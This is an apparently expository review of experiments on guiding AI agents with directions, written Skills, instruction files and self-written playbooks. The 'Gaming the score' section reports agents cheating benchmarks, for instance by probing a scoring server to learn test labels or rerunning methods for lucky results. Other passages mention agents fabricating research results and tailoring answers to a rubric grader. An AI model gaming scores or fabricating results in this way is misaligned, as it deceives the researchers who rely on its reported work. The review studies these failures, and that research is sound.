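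The agents without directions soon converged on a few similar ideas, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The researchers sorted every idea into one of eleven families and measured the variety with Shannon entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of agents working in family i. Nine agents in nine different families have an entropy of 3.17 bits. The entropy is 0.92 bits if six work in one family and three in another, and zero if all nine work in the same family. Entropy stayed higher in the group with assigned directions. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes a similar tendency in automated research generally, where agents settle on small refinements of the current best result when nobody outside the loop supplies a direction.

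The evidence for assigning directions comes from one team of nine agents in each condition. Agents in a team read one another's findings, so a lucky discovery by one could help all nine. The experiment is therefore closer to a comparison of two runs than of eighteen, and chance could account for much of the difference in final scores.

A larger follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), found no such benefit. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would reduce faults such as deception and flattery in small models. In 30 runs the agents started from an idea written by an experienced human researcher, and in another 30 they chose their own direction. The two sets performed about equally well.

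Chen and colleagues also tested variety directly, on the problem of making a model refuse disguised harmful requests. Teams of five agents received five different human ideas, one shared idea, or none, with seven runs of each kind. The teams with five ideas began with more variety than those with one, at 1.9 bits against 1.5, but the difference had disappeared after about 20 methods. Variety later fell to around 0.4 bits in all three kinds of team. The teams without a human idea finished slightly ahead, but within the margin of error.

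The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because their setups differed. Chen and colleagues used a newer model and gave it detailed proposals instead of vague hints, and all their agents began with a shared survey of the literature, which may have drawn them towards the same methods. But the follow-up had far more runs, so the benefit Wen and colleagues saw may depend on the model and problem. Losing variety may not be harmful in itself. When a reliable score shows that one family of methods works best, it makes sense for agents to switch to it, and Chen and colleagues found no correlation between variety and progress across their ten problems.

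Wen and colleagues also reported that agents performed worse when required to follow a fixed workflow: propose an idea, write a plan, write the code, run a quick test, train the model in full, analyse the results, and repeat. This sequence pushed agents into full training too soon. Without it, they could first run a small experiment to test a doubtful assumption. Giving agents a list of specific ideas that Claude had generated in advance also worked much worse than giving them vague directions.

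This evidence is weaker than the evidence for assigned directions. It comes from logs that the researchers kept while building the system, and they call the findings "not validated at full scale". They saw the same pattern in many development runs but published no scores for it. Anthropic wrote in its summary for general readers that too much structure hurt progress badly, a stronger claim than the published evidence supports. The workflow they tested may also have been a bad one. A procedure that told agents to test their riskiest assumption with a small experiment before any full training would have avoided the fault they describe.

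Chen and colleagues later used a fairly strict procedure themselves. Before each training run, an agent had to consult the literature survey and the leaderboard, search the web, rank several candidate methods, and write a short paper on its choice. A separate model then had to approve the code. The agents still found methods that beat the best proposals from 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours per idea and no chance to revise. The researchers didn't test the agents without the procedure, so it may have made the results worse. But some steps were meant to make the work easier to check. For instance, the agent had to finish the paper before seeing any results, so it couldn't invent a justification afterwards.

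### Gaming the score

The nine weak-to-strong agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. In the mathematics task, the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so one agent ignored the teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. In the coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge to see whether the code worked. Others trained the same method with many random starting points and kept the luckiest result.

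In the most elaborate trick, the agents used the scoring server to reveal the test answers. Every question had two possible labels, so an agent could change its prediction on only one question and resubmit. If the score rose, the new label was right. The agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about.

The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and fixing one tended to lead to another. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight, at around ten in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that cheated. This required human inspection, even though the problem was scored automatically.

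In the follow-up, Chen and colleagues built much more of the protection against cheating into the harness. Agents submitted a trained model instead of predictions, never saw the test questions, and could not read the data for a further hidden test. Monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating, mostly because the agent had rerun a method hoping for a luckier score. None of the flagged methods became a final result, but the count includes only the cheating that the monitors caught.

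A benchmark score can be misleading even when the agent hasn't cheated. Chen and colleagues had agents improve a model's resistance to hidden malicious instructions, using a single benchmark. The best method closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark. On two others that test for the same weakness, it closed 2% of the gap on one and made the result 12% worse on the other. They recommend scoring agents on as many benchmarks as possible.

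Wen and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical account it had scored 0.78, while the best method had scored 0.97. The researchers suspected that their simple way of extracting the model's preferences was at fault, and they had tried only one method, so the result doesn't prove that nothing would transfer. The later study had more success, with agents running Claude Sonnet 5 training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to a score of 65% on an automated behaviour audit, compared with 72% for the released model.

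### What light guidance leaves out when there is no score

Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision partly because it has a single objective measure of success. The company acknowledges that most problems in the field are much less neat. An agent learned from its score within hours that an idea was poor, so the vague starting directions could be enough.

Agents' convergence would also be harder to interpret without a score. In the experiments, agents often converged on a method because it scored well. Nine agents planning how to enter a new market might choose the same plan because it resembles what they have read, and their agreement could be mistaken for evidence that the plan is good.

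The AES run shows that people can do without an automatic score if they do the checking themselves. But the checking still took its researchers hundreds of hours, even though they could break the attack into parts that a computer could test. The short messages helped with the search but did not reduce the time spent checking.

A broader test of light guidance had worse results. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) describes three leading agents that wrote research papers in 13 areas of computer science with a minimal harness. Their main weakness was experimental rigour. They often failed to plan experiments properly, carry them out or report them faithfully, and they fabricated some results. A reviewer that saw only the manuscript could not compare its claims with what the agent had run. The study suggests that any check needs access to the code and data as well as the paper,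 but it doesn't establish whether a longer instruction would have prevented the fabrication.

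## Written procedures tested in eleven fields

SkillsBench, which Li and colleagues released in February 2026, has the same agent try the same task with and without a written procedure, and a program then tests each result. Its tasks are much smaller than OpenAI's cycle double cover problem and Anthropic's AES search, but OpenAI published no run of its prompt without the search rules, and Anthropic reported no search without the researcher's messages.

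### How the benchmark works

The procedures are Skills, many of which include templates or worked examples. In one task, the agent has to build Excel pivot tables from population and income data, and the Skill explains step by step how to create them with a particular software library. Each task also has a reference solution and tests, both hidden from the agent. The request never mentions the Skills, so the agent has to find the relevant ones itself.

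Li and colleagues banned Skills from including the task's file names, special constants, expected outputs or the exact commands that would solve it, because a Skill that contained the answer would invalidate the comparison. Each Skill also had to apply to a class of problems. An automated check looked for leaked answers, and people then reviewed every task. They accepted 86 of 322 submissions and dropped two that they couldn't run properly, leaving 84 tasks in 11 fields.

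Agents worked with no Skill, with a Skill written by an expert, or with an instruction to write one to five Skills of their own before starting. The researchers tested seven pairs of model and harness: four Claude models in Claude Code, two Gemini models in Gemini CLI, and GPT-5.2 in Codex. They did not ask the Gemini models to write their own Skills. The experiment produced 7,308 valid runs.

### What the expert-written procedures changed

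The average pass rate rose from 24.3% without Skills to 40.6% with expert-written ones. All seven pairs improved, by 13.6 to 23.3 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.5 costs five times as much per token as Claude Haiku 4.5, but Haiku with Skills passed more often (27.7%) than Opus without them.

Li and colleagues also report the normalised gain, a measure borrowed from physics teaching. It divides the improvement by the largest improvement that was possible:

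g = (pass rate with Skills − pass rate without) / (100 − pass rate without)

With the Skills, Opus 4.5's score rose from 22.0% to 45.3%, a gain of 23.3 points out of a possible 78.0. Its normalised gain (g) was therefore 29.9%, meaning that the Skills removed about 30% of its failures. Absolute and normalised gain can rank models differently. Haiku 4.5 gained 16.7 points and GPT-5.2 gained 14.1, but GPT-5.2 had the larger normalised gain, 20.3% against 18.8%, because it started from a higher score.

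Results varied widely between tasks. No model passed the pivot table task without the Skill, and the average pass rate with it was 85.7%. But agents did worse with Skills on 16 of the 84 tasks. Li and colleagues concluded from later runs that a harmful Skill often prescribed a method that was correct but too elaborate, or replaced a simpler approach that the agent would otherwise have used.

Some of these losses may be chance. Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, reanalysed 8,769 public runs of the benchmark, which included at most three attempts per agent, task and condition. An agent that passes a task 70% of the time, with or without the Skill, has a 34% chance of passing all three attempts without it. A single failure with the Skill would then look like harm. Of 83 tasks, 30 improved significantly with the Skill and none got significantly worse, but the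 analysis could reliably detect only losses larger than about 24 to 30 points.

Zhang and Long then rechecked the cases where a Skill appeared to do harm, using attempts they had set aside. The average loss shrank from 55.6 points to 6.9. The 95% interval ran from 0.7 to 12.9, so the loss probably wasn't zero. Some Skills do seem to make agents perform worse, but the data aren't enough to identify which ones.

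### What changed in the latest version

Li and colleagues have since enlarged the benchmark, tested newer models and redrawn the boundaries between fields. The paper's latest version gives different figures for most of its main results:

| | February 2026 | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and fields | 84 in 11 | 87 in 8 |
| Pairs of model and harness | 7 | 18 |
| Average pass rate without Skills | 24.3% | 33.9% |
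| Average pass rate with expert-written Skills | 40.6% | 50.5% |
| Smallest and largest gain for a pair | 13.6 and 23.3 points | 4.1 and 25.7 points |
| Gain in software engineering | 4.5 points | 11.6 points |
| Largest gain in any field | 51.9 points (healthcare) | 28.8 points (natural science) |
| Tasks that went worse | 16 | 13 |
| Effect of comprehensive Skills | −2.9 points | +0.7 points |
| Effect of Skills written by the model | −1.3 points on average | −8.1 to −11.5 points |

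The average gain has barely changed, from 16.2 to 16.6 points, even though the newer models score much higher without help. Gains now vary much less between fields. Healthcare is no longer a separate field, and the field of mathematics and operations research now has the smallest gain, at 9.7 points.

### Focused and comprehensive guidance

The February paper recommended two or three focused modules over comprehensive documentation. The newer figures partly support this advice. Tasks with one Skill gained 18.0 points, those with two or three gained 19.0, and those with four or more gained 10.1. The length of the Skills mattered more. Compact Skills raised scores by 19.0 points, standard-length ones by 21.5, detailed ones by 14.5, and comprehensive ones by almost nothing.

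A long manual may distract the agent or contain conflicting advice. The tasks with the longest manuals may also be harder to help with, since these comparisons are between different tasks. A fairer test would give agents short and long Skills for the same task. *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026) describes an attempt to rewrite the Skills for 30 SkillsBench tasks without changing their content. With so few tasks, the study had limited power to detect differences smaller than about 8 to 16 points, and the 8.9-point gap between three Skills and four is near the bottom of that range.

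Writers can learn more from what the best Skills contain than from how long they are. Li and colleagues examined the ten tasks with the largest gains and found that the Skills contained scripts with sensible default settings, the names of authoritative data sources, and warnings about which file formats the tests would accept. They advise writers to concentrate on details that an agent can't infer, even if this leaves the document incomplete. The list of graph-theory errors in OpenAI's cycle double cover prompt is an example of this kind of guidance.

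### Procedures that the models wrote or ignored

When the models wrote their own Skills first, they did slightly worse on average than with none. GPT-5.2 lost 5.6 points, and only Claude Opus 4.6 improved, by 1.4. Some of the Skills were too vague to help, and in specialised fields the models often failed to identify the need for special knowledge. A model that writes a procedure before starting work can draw only on its existing knowledge and guesses. This limit doesn't apply to procedures written after feedback on earlier attempts.

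The losses are larger in the latest version because the procedure changed. The Skills were written in one stage with a tool made by Anthropic, and the agent then had to solve the task with only those Skills. Li and colleagues found that some Skills contained confident errors, but also that agents sometimes never found the new Skills and that writing them took effort away from the task, so the losses reflect more than the quality of the writing.

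Agents also neglected good Skills. In the February runs, Codex often acknowledged a Skill's content and then worked out its own solution. It still gained 14.1 points on average, so it can't have done this every time. In later runs, most agents opened the relevant Skills, but opening one didn't guarantee success. Results also depended on the harness. With the same Skills, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 60.8% of the time in Google's own harness and 52.8% in the open-source OpenHands harness.

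An agent may be right to ignore a procedure that doesn't suit the task. But if it mentions a Skill approvingly, the person who wrote the Skill can wrongly assume the agent is following it. Only a record of the agent's actions shows whether it did.

### Tasks chosen to suit their Skills

The 16-point average gain was measured under favourable conditions. Contributors had to confirm that a task was "significantly easier with Skills", and the maintainers rejected tasks that agents could solve without procedural guidance. This selection is reasonable for a benchmark meant to compare Skills, but it makes a large average gain much more likely. Li and colleagues also rated the benchmark's Skills at 10.1 out of 12 for quality, compared with 6.2 for public Skills in general.

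*SkillsBench Review* adds that the same people wrote the tasks and the Skills. One task asks the agent to compare hedge fund holdings between the second and third quarters of 2025, and its Skill includes a script for comparing exactly those quarters. The script doesn't contain the answer, but most users would have only a procedure written for a slightly different purpose. The review concludes that the average gain may be an upper bound. It suggests having one person write the task and another write the Skill from a general description.

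According to the paper's latest version, contributors write Skills independently of the benchmark, from public sources or their own experience. That answers the complaint in principle, but the review found from the files that the task's author had submitted every Skill examined.

Zhang and Long compared each task's request, Skill and tests, and found three tasks where the tests enforced a rule that only the Skill revealed. In one, the agent has to find the earthquake farthest from the edge of the Pacific plate and report the distance. The tests accept only answers within 0.01 km of 3,878.27 km, a figure that depends on a particular map projection named in the Skill but not in the request. An agent that correctly identified the earthquake and measured the distance over a sphere would get 3,552.98 km and fail. In their February paper, Li and colleagues had attributed a failed answer of 3,562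 km to a wrong coordinate for the plate boundary. That answer is so close to the distance over a sphere that the agent's choice of method is at least as likely a cause.

Another of the three tasks concerns proteins in cancer cells, and it is one of only two healthcare tasks in the February benchmark. The task requires a spreadsheet with formulas, but the tests read only the results stored in the file. Zhang and Long tested two copies with identical formulas. The copy with stored results passed all six tests, and the one without passed three. Excel would have calculated the missing results when a user opened the file. The Skill's advice to recalculate before saving is good, but following it affected the test score far more than it would affect a user.

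The protein task had gained 74.3 points in February. If the healthcare figure of 51.9 is a simple average of the field's two tasks, the other one gained about 30. Leaving out all three faulty tasks lowers the average gain in Zhang and Long's data from 17.6 to 15.3 points. There is still an overall benefit, but the most quoted figure for a single field is not very reliable.

### Whether any extra text would help

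A Skill also makes the prompt longer, and perhaps any text that looks like professional guidance leads an agent to work more carefully. SkillsBench can't rule this out, because none of its agents received irrelevant text of the same length. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and list such a control as future work.

In *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026), agents passed 67.5% of data-science tasks with Skills written by a model, 66.9% with equally long guidance about office supplies, and 68.3% with neither, so neither kind of text helped. *Signal or Noise?* (2026) describes a similar control for web development, where Skills lowered performance on average. A few Skills helped, and the losses were on easy tasks. The problem seemed to be the added length for some models and the content for others.

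Designing the control is difficult because a placebo can prompt the behavior the Skill is meant to teach. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (2026) used general advice on news writing as a placebo for a Skill with specific style rules. The placebo contained none of the rules, yet one model followed a rule about the word "over" in 15 of 43 short texts with the placebo, compared with 1 without it. Presumably, the model had learned newspaper style in training and the general advice brought it out. A placebo on an unrelated subject avoids this problem.

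These results make it unlikely that length alone explains the largest gains in SkillsBench. Advice about office supplies, however long, would not teach an agent to create a pivot table. Part of the smaller gains could still come from reminding the model of things it already knew.

### Instruction files in code repositories

Programmers widely adopted written guidance for agents before anyone tested it properly. More than 60,000 public code repositories contain an instruction file for agents, and the companies that sell coding agents recommend writing one. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measured whether these files help agents fix bugs and add features.

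The researchers used two sets of tasks. One was an existing collection of 300 tasks from 11 popular Python projects, none of which had an instruction file. The other was a new collection of 138 tasks from 12 less well-known projects whose developers had written such files, averaging 641 words. Four agents tried every task once without a file and once with a file generated by a model. On the second set, they also tried each task with the developers' own file. The researchers then used tests to check whether the new code worked.

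None of the files changed the success rate significantly. Generated files lowered it by 0.5% on the popular projects and 2% on the others. The developers' files raised it by 2.4%, but a difference at least that large would appear about one time in five if the files had no effect. Generated files increased costs by 20% and 23% on the two sets, and the developers' files by up to 19%. In SkillsBench, by contrast, skills raised GPT-5.2's pass rate by 14.1 points for a 12% increase in cost per run, from $1.85 to $2.07.

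The files failed even though the agents followed them. Agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when none did. Agents given a file also ran more tests and read more of the project's code, which explains much of the extra cost. GPT-5.1 Mini wasted effort by searching for the instruction file and reading it several times, although the harness had already put it in the prompt. Many files included a project overview, but agents with an overview did not reach the relevant code sooner.

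The evidence on time and token use is mixed. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) mentions another study that found savings in both for Codex agents. On success rates, other work with Skills is consistent with the findings of Gloaguen and colleagues. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) reports that a benchmark of Skills in software repositories showed limited gains, and that some Skills did harm because they conflicted with the project.

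The results differ from those of SkillsBench partly because of how the tasks were selected. Gloaguen and colleagues used changes that developers had actually made, without considering whether an instruction file would help. Their tests also checked only whether the code worked. The files did get agents to use certain tools and follow certain conventions, which a team may want for reasons that such tests don't measure. Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to include only requirements that the project's documentation doesn't already cover, and to leave out generated instruction files for now.

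### Whether guidance helps most where the model knows least

Li and colleagues suggest that Skills help most in fields whose procedures are rare in training data, and least in fields that models have trained on heavily. The instruction-file results fit this explanation, because models have trained on an enormous amount of Python. Gloaguen and colleagues say the files might matter more for less common programming languages.

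The February comparison between healthcare and software engineering is weak evidence because healthcare had only two tasks. The latest version allows a better test, if the pass rate without Skills roughly measures what a model already knows. Finance had the lowest rate, 19.1%, and gained 14.2 points, while natural science had one of the highest, 42.0%, and gained the most. Across the eight fields, the correlation between the starting rate and the gain is about −0.15, where −1 would mean that the gain fell in exact proportion as the starting rate rose. With only eight fields, a correlation this weak can't be distinguished from no relationship.

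The starting rate is an imperfect measure, since a low rate can also mean that the tasks are long or the tests are strict. The results for individual models also don't fit a simple version of the explanation. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the lowest pass rate without Skills, 16.0%, and gained the least, 4.1 points. A model apparently needs some ability before it can use a procedure.

The pattern is clearer for tasks that an agent already passed at least 80% of the time. On these, Zhang and Long found that the Skill made no difference on average in the attempts they had set aside. This is partly because an agent near 100% has little room to improve.

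An agent can also know a field well and still lack the one detail that a task requires. A Skill can fill that gap only if it contains the missing detail. In the earthquake task, the models had surely read about map projections, but they had no way of knowing which one the tests required. An agent would likewise need to be told a hospital's rules for recording a dose or a firm's definition of an active customer.

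This suggests that a well-organised procedure may not make up for a lack of expertise. The most useful Skills came from people who knew the task and its likely errors. In a field where nobody has that knowledge yet, a writer can offer only general advice about how to search and check. SkillsBench did not test such advice separately.

*When Skills Don't Help* (2026) proposes that the benefit of Skills depends on feedback as well as knowledge. It reanalyses 180 runs of an agent in hacking exercises, where Skills raised the success rate by 8.9 points, with a 95% interval from −6.8 to 24.6. The weak result needs explaining because models do need expert help in security. The paper suggests that the agent's tools gave it so much feedback on each action that written advice added little. If that is right, written guidance would help most where the environment gives little feedback, which is also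 where people rely on it most. But the paper proposed this explanation after finding no significant effect, and testing it would require further experiments that vary the amount of feedback.

### Finished work that fails the tests

Every SkillsBench task came with a verifier, whose tests Li and colleagues needed to find out whether the guidance had worked. The benchmark can therefore measure how guidance changes results, but it can't show that guidance replaces checking.

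The failure analysis gives some idea of what a user without tests would face. The most common failure in February was an output with the right files and structure but wrong values. Without Skills, about 41% of runs failed this way and 22% passed. With expert-written Skills, about 28% failed this way and 39% passed. If a user noticed every other kind of failure, such as a missing file or a run that timed out, about 65% of the outputs that looked complete would be wrong without Skills and 42% with them.

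That is a substantial improvement, and it would directly benefit a user who could run the tests. Without the tests, a user would have reports that all looked finished and no way to tell which two in five were wrong. The models are now better, so the proportions will have changed, but agents with Skills still fail about half the time in the latest version.

The verifiers also limited what work the benchmark could include. *SkillsBench Review* gives the example of a lawyer who proposes a task on whether a court would enforce a non-compete clause. The maintainers would have to reject it because no program can test the answer. The review suggests that experts could compare pairs of outputs without knowing which agent had the Skill. This would extend the experiment to law, medicine and management, but it would be expensive because an expert would have to read every pair.

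## Instructions that agents write from experience

The models in SkillsBench wrote their own Skills before starting a task, but this didn't help on average. An agent can also write its instructions after an attempt, as Anthropic's model did when it rewrote its harness during the AES run. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) turned this practice into a fixed procedure, ACE, in *Agentic Context Engineering*. The agent keeps a playbook, a growing list of lessons that it reads before each task, and the model is not retrained.

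### Adding one entry at a time

ACE divides the work among three roles, and in the main tests the same model played all of them. The Generator attempts a task with the playbook in its prompt and notes which entries helped or misled it. The Reflector reads the record of the attempt and any error message, test result or correct answer, then works out what went right or wrong. The Curator turns these conclusions into short new entries, which an ordinary program merges into the playbook.

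Each entry holds one small piece of advice, such as a strategy or a common mistake. It also has an identifier and two counters that record how often the agent marked it helpful or harmful. The program adds new entries, updates the counters on old ones, and merges entries that mean nearly the same thing. An agent can build the playbook before the test by going through a set of training tasks up to five times. It can also learn during the test, answering each question before drawing lessons from it.

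### How a rewrite can destroy a playbook

Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method, had a model rewrite the whole text at every step. Zhang and colleagues tracked it on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which agents write code to run errands such as splitting a household bill. After 60 steps, the text was 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the text to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%. The agent had scored 63.7% without any such text.

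A model reproducing a long document tends to shorten it. The next rewrite starts from the shortened version, so the missing details are lost unless the agent learns them again. When the playbook consists of separate entries, a bad update affects only the entries it touches. Zhang and colleagues also ran ACE with full rewrites, which raised the average score on AppWorld's normal test set from 53.3% to 56.9%. With single-entry updates, the score reached 70.3%, so most of the gain depended on how the agent saved its lessons.

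Adding entries without removing any can also ruin a playbook. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) describes an ACE agent that could only add entries. It trained for 1,000 steps on FiNER, a test of labelling figures in company filings, and its playbook grew to 919 entries and about 147,000 tokens. Accuracy peaked at 57% after 150 steps and ended at 7%. By then, more than 90% of the agent's responses had no readable answer or the wrong number of labels, so most of them failed on format, regardless of what the agent knew about finance.

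Zhang and colleagues let their version merge and prune playbook entries. It scored about 78% on FiNER whether they capped the playbook at 10,000 tokens or 100,000. The higher cap made no difference on this test, although they argue that models benefit from long, detailed playbooks.

### Gains with and without an answer key

The main results, for the model DeepSeek-V3.1, depend on whether the Reflector could see the correct answers:

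| | No playbook | Trained beforehand, with answers | Trained beforehand, without answers | Learning during the test, without answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (average of four completion rates) | 42.4% | 59.4% | 57.2% | 59.5% |
| FiNER (labelling figures) | 70.7% | 78.3% | 71.1% | 67.3% |
| Formula (financial calculations) | 67.5% | 85.5% | 83.0% | 78.5% |

On AppWorld, having the correct answers hardly mattered, because the agent ran its code and saw whether it worked. On FiNER, the agent chooses among 139 types of label and gets no sign when it picks the wrong one. Without the answers, almost all of the gain on FiNER disappeared, and an agent that learned during the test did worse than one with no playbook. On Formula, most of the gain remained, perhaps because a model can notice a nonsensical calculation more easily than a plausible but wrong label.

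Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method depends critically on feedback quality. Their widely quoted gains of 10.6 points on agent tasks and 8.6 on finance are averages over competing methods and come mostly from settings with usable feedback.

### Prompts improved by reading failures

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, kept the full rewrite but tested each new version before accepting it. Their procedure works as follows:

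1. Start with a simple prompt, and set aside some training examples for comparing prompts.
2. Choose a prompt from the pool of candidates and run it on a few of the other examples.
3. Show a model the prompt, the record of the run, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message, and ask it for a better prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same few examples, and discard it unless the score improves.
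5. If it does improve, add the new prompt to the pool and score it on the examples set aside in step 1.
6. Repeat until the budget of trial runs runs out, then return the prompt with the best average on those examples.

In step 2, GEPA finds the top-scoring prompts for each comparison example, drops any prompt that another one dominates, and picks at random among the rest. A prompt that leads on six examples is three times as likely to be chosen as one that leads on two. Across four benchmarks, this method raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the procedure always revised the best prompt so far.

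The HotpotQA benchmark has questions that need information from more than one document. The starting prompt was a one-line request for a search query. The final prompt included an explanation that the first search usually covers only part of the question and that the second should look for what is missing. For example, if the first document gave the population of a small parish and the question was about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

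Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights. The small model Qwen3 8B averaged 45.2% over six benchmarks at the start, 48.9% after GRPO and 54.9% with GEPA. GRPO used 24,000 trial runs per benchmark, while GEPA used about 3,900 on average, most of them to compare prompts.

The claim that GEPA needs "up to 35x fewer" runs than reinforcement learning comes from a benchmark on following instructions, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 runs. Reinforcement learning was a weak baseline there, since it left the model slightly worse than before. On competition mathematics, reinforcement learning scored 38% and GEPA 32%. A prompt can explain what to search for next, but it may help less with a skill that the model has to acquire through practice.

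Zhang and colleagues, who developed ACE, compared it with GEPA on AppWorld and found that ACE gained 17 points and GEPA only 4. They acknowledge that short instructions may work better for tasks like HotpotQA. Both methods gained the most from scored training examples.

### Whether earlier lessons help with later tasks

In *ContinualSkillBench*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 tasks in each of five fields: law, finance, healthcare, mathematics and office work. The tasks ran from easy to hard, and later ones often needed skills from earlier ones. In finance, for example, agents first had to find a cash balance in a table and later had to work out a company's cost of capital. After each task, the agent received a score and feedback, and could write or revise Skills. For comparison, agents also did every task with no memory of the others.

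Experience helped in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and field, and the average score rose from 0.44 to 0.51 out of 1. However, the gain may not have come from the Skills. With two of the models and three of the fields, Guan and colleagues tried a third condition, in which the agent could see its earlier work and feedback but couldn't write Skills. The average score in these tests was 0.469 with no memory, 0.585 with the record alone, and 0.582 with both the record and Skills.

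On questions with one exact answer, agents with Skills did better in five of six comparisons and tied in the sixth. But they did worse in five of six on open-ended questions, which another model marked against a rubric. Guan and colleagues suggest that a Skill can tie the agent too closely to earlier solutions. Writing more Skills was no advantage. GPT-4o wrote 384 across the five fields, compared with GPT-5.3-Codex's 205, but reused them less often.

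Some of what agents learned was about the grader. In a Skill for medical questions, Claude Opus 4.7 noted that the grader might be a model with a rubric, and advised covering several dimensions, including citations and differences between countries. Doing so may raise the score without improving the advice a patient gets.

In this experiment the feedback continued to the last task. *SkillEvoReg* (2026) used the same benchmark under conditions closer to working without a verifier. The agent learned from the first 50 tasks, then did the other 50 with its Skills frozen. In mathematics, a method that limited the growth of the Skills used a quarter less text than the standard method and scored 69.5, against 67.9. The difference in score came entirely from answers marked by rubric.

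### Guidance as stored verification

A good playbook entry records what the agent tried and whether a test or an answer key showed that it worked. An agent can then use that result on tasks where it can't run a check. But the earlier check showed only that the advice worked on the old tasks, so the new tasks have to resemble them in the ways that matter to the advice.

Suppose a rule raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points on tasks it fits and lowers it by 30 on tasks it doesn't. If it fits a share s of the new tasks, its average effect is 10s − 30(1 − s) percentage points, which is positive only if s is above 75%. One can test whether the rule helps if there is a verifier, but otherwise somebody has to judge from the wording whether the new tasks are similar enough.

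Pham, Nguyen and colleagues found a rule like this in an ACE playbook for AppWorld in *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (2026). The agent had learned to supply a non-empty answer whenever it reported a task as complete, but many AppWorld tasks ask for an action and expect no answer. With such rules in its prompt, the agent gave an answer on 69.0% of those tasks, compared with 37.5% without them.

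The Reflector had marked this rule helpful 123 times and never harmful. It received only a pass or fail result for each attempt, and it never compared attempts with and without the rule. When its input showed which individual tests had failed, it wrote no such rule.

The procedure was still unreliable with better feedback. Pham and colleagues used detailed test results to build three playbooks from the same tasks in different orders. The agent scored 82.5%, 58.9% and 30.0% with these playbooks, and 78.4% without one. In the study's worst case, which had only pass-or-fail feedback, a playbook lowered the agent's score by 69.6 points. These results are much less favourable than those of Zhang and colleagues. The two studies used different models, and Pham's version of ACE never removed a lesson.

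Pham and colleagues repaired the playbooks with a randomised experiment. They sorted the lessons into eight blocks by topic and, for every practice task, included or left out each block with equal probability. The estimated effect of a block is

effect = average success with the block − average success without it

Tasks get the block at random, so differences in difficulty tend to cancel out. The researchers kept the blocks with a positive effect, then used fresh practice tasks to choose among the trimmed playbooks, the full ones and no playbook at all. Average success was 66.9% with this method, compared with 55.5% with the full playbook and 54.1% with none. Success averaged 53.8% when the agent's own markings determined which lessons to keep. The method needs hundreds of scored practice runs, so it can't be used in a field that never had a verifier.

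### Wrong feedback and no feedback

A playbook can remain useful even if a few of its lessons are bad. Zhang and colleagues told the Reflector to produce harmful advice at regular intervals while the agent trained on FiNER. The agent scored 76.1% with harmful advice at every fifth step, compared with 78.3% with none. It scored below the model without a playbook only when the advice was harmful at every step. In the milder cases, though, most lessons came from sound feedback. A grader that makes the same mistake every time would be more dangerous, because the lessons drawn from its feedback would be consistent with one another.

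The form of the lesson also affects how far an error spreads. *LiSA* (2026) tested systems that learn safety rules from reports of failures, some of them mislabelled. Broad rules worked best when the reports were accurate, but a single wrong report could influence many later decisions. Looking up individual past cases limited the damage but carried over less well to new cases. *LiSA*'s own system uses a broad rule only once enough evidence supports it, and it kept most of its gain despite the wrong labels.

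Without outside feedback, an agent can keep revising its instructions without improving them. In *SkillLearnBench* (2026), an agent revised its Skills over four rounds. Outside feedback improved them, but when the agent relied on its own feedback, it rearranged the text without adding what was missing and drifted away from correct procedures.

### New models and new fields

Lessons often carry over from one model to another. Agrawal and colleagues took prompts that GEPA had developed with Qwen3 8B and gave them unchanged to GPT-4.1 Mini, whose average rose from 53.0% to 62.0%. Prompts developed for GPT-4.1 Mini itself reached 65.2%. *CoEvoSkills* (2026) reports that Skills refined by Claude Opus 4.6 raised six other models' pass rates on SkillsBench by about 35 to 44 points.

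Transfer was less reliable in *SkillGen* (2026), where 30% of 120 transfers between models lowered the score and 42% raised it by more than 5 points. According to *WikiSkill* (2026), whether a transfer helps depends on whether the Skill describes a general procedure or a workaround for one model. In one odd case, a small model's Skills for office documents lowered its own score from 30.2% to 28.5% but raised a larger model's from 42.1% to 52.9%. These experiments changed the model using the Skills but mostly kept the same type of task, so the earlier checks were still relevant.

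Instructions are harder to transfer to a different task. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), a Skill for PDF files developed in one professional role lowered scores by 4.8 to 7.5 points when agents used it in another. Transfer worked better in *Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which used six programming benchmarks ranging from short puzzles to machine-learning research. On each benchmark, the agent could use only lessons from the other five. GPT-5-mini solved 56.0% of the tasks within three attempts, up from 52.3%.

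General lessons helped more than records of exact commands. One agent copied an old command into a new task, where the software no longer accepted it. Most of the benefit came from working habits, such as inspecting the code first and testing every change; specific algorithms accounted for only 5.5%. These habits carried over partly because all six benchmarks involve writing and running code. Moving from programming to hospital management would be a far bigger shift, and the habit of testing every change would help little if the agent had nothing to run.

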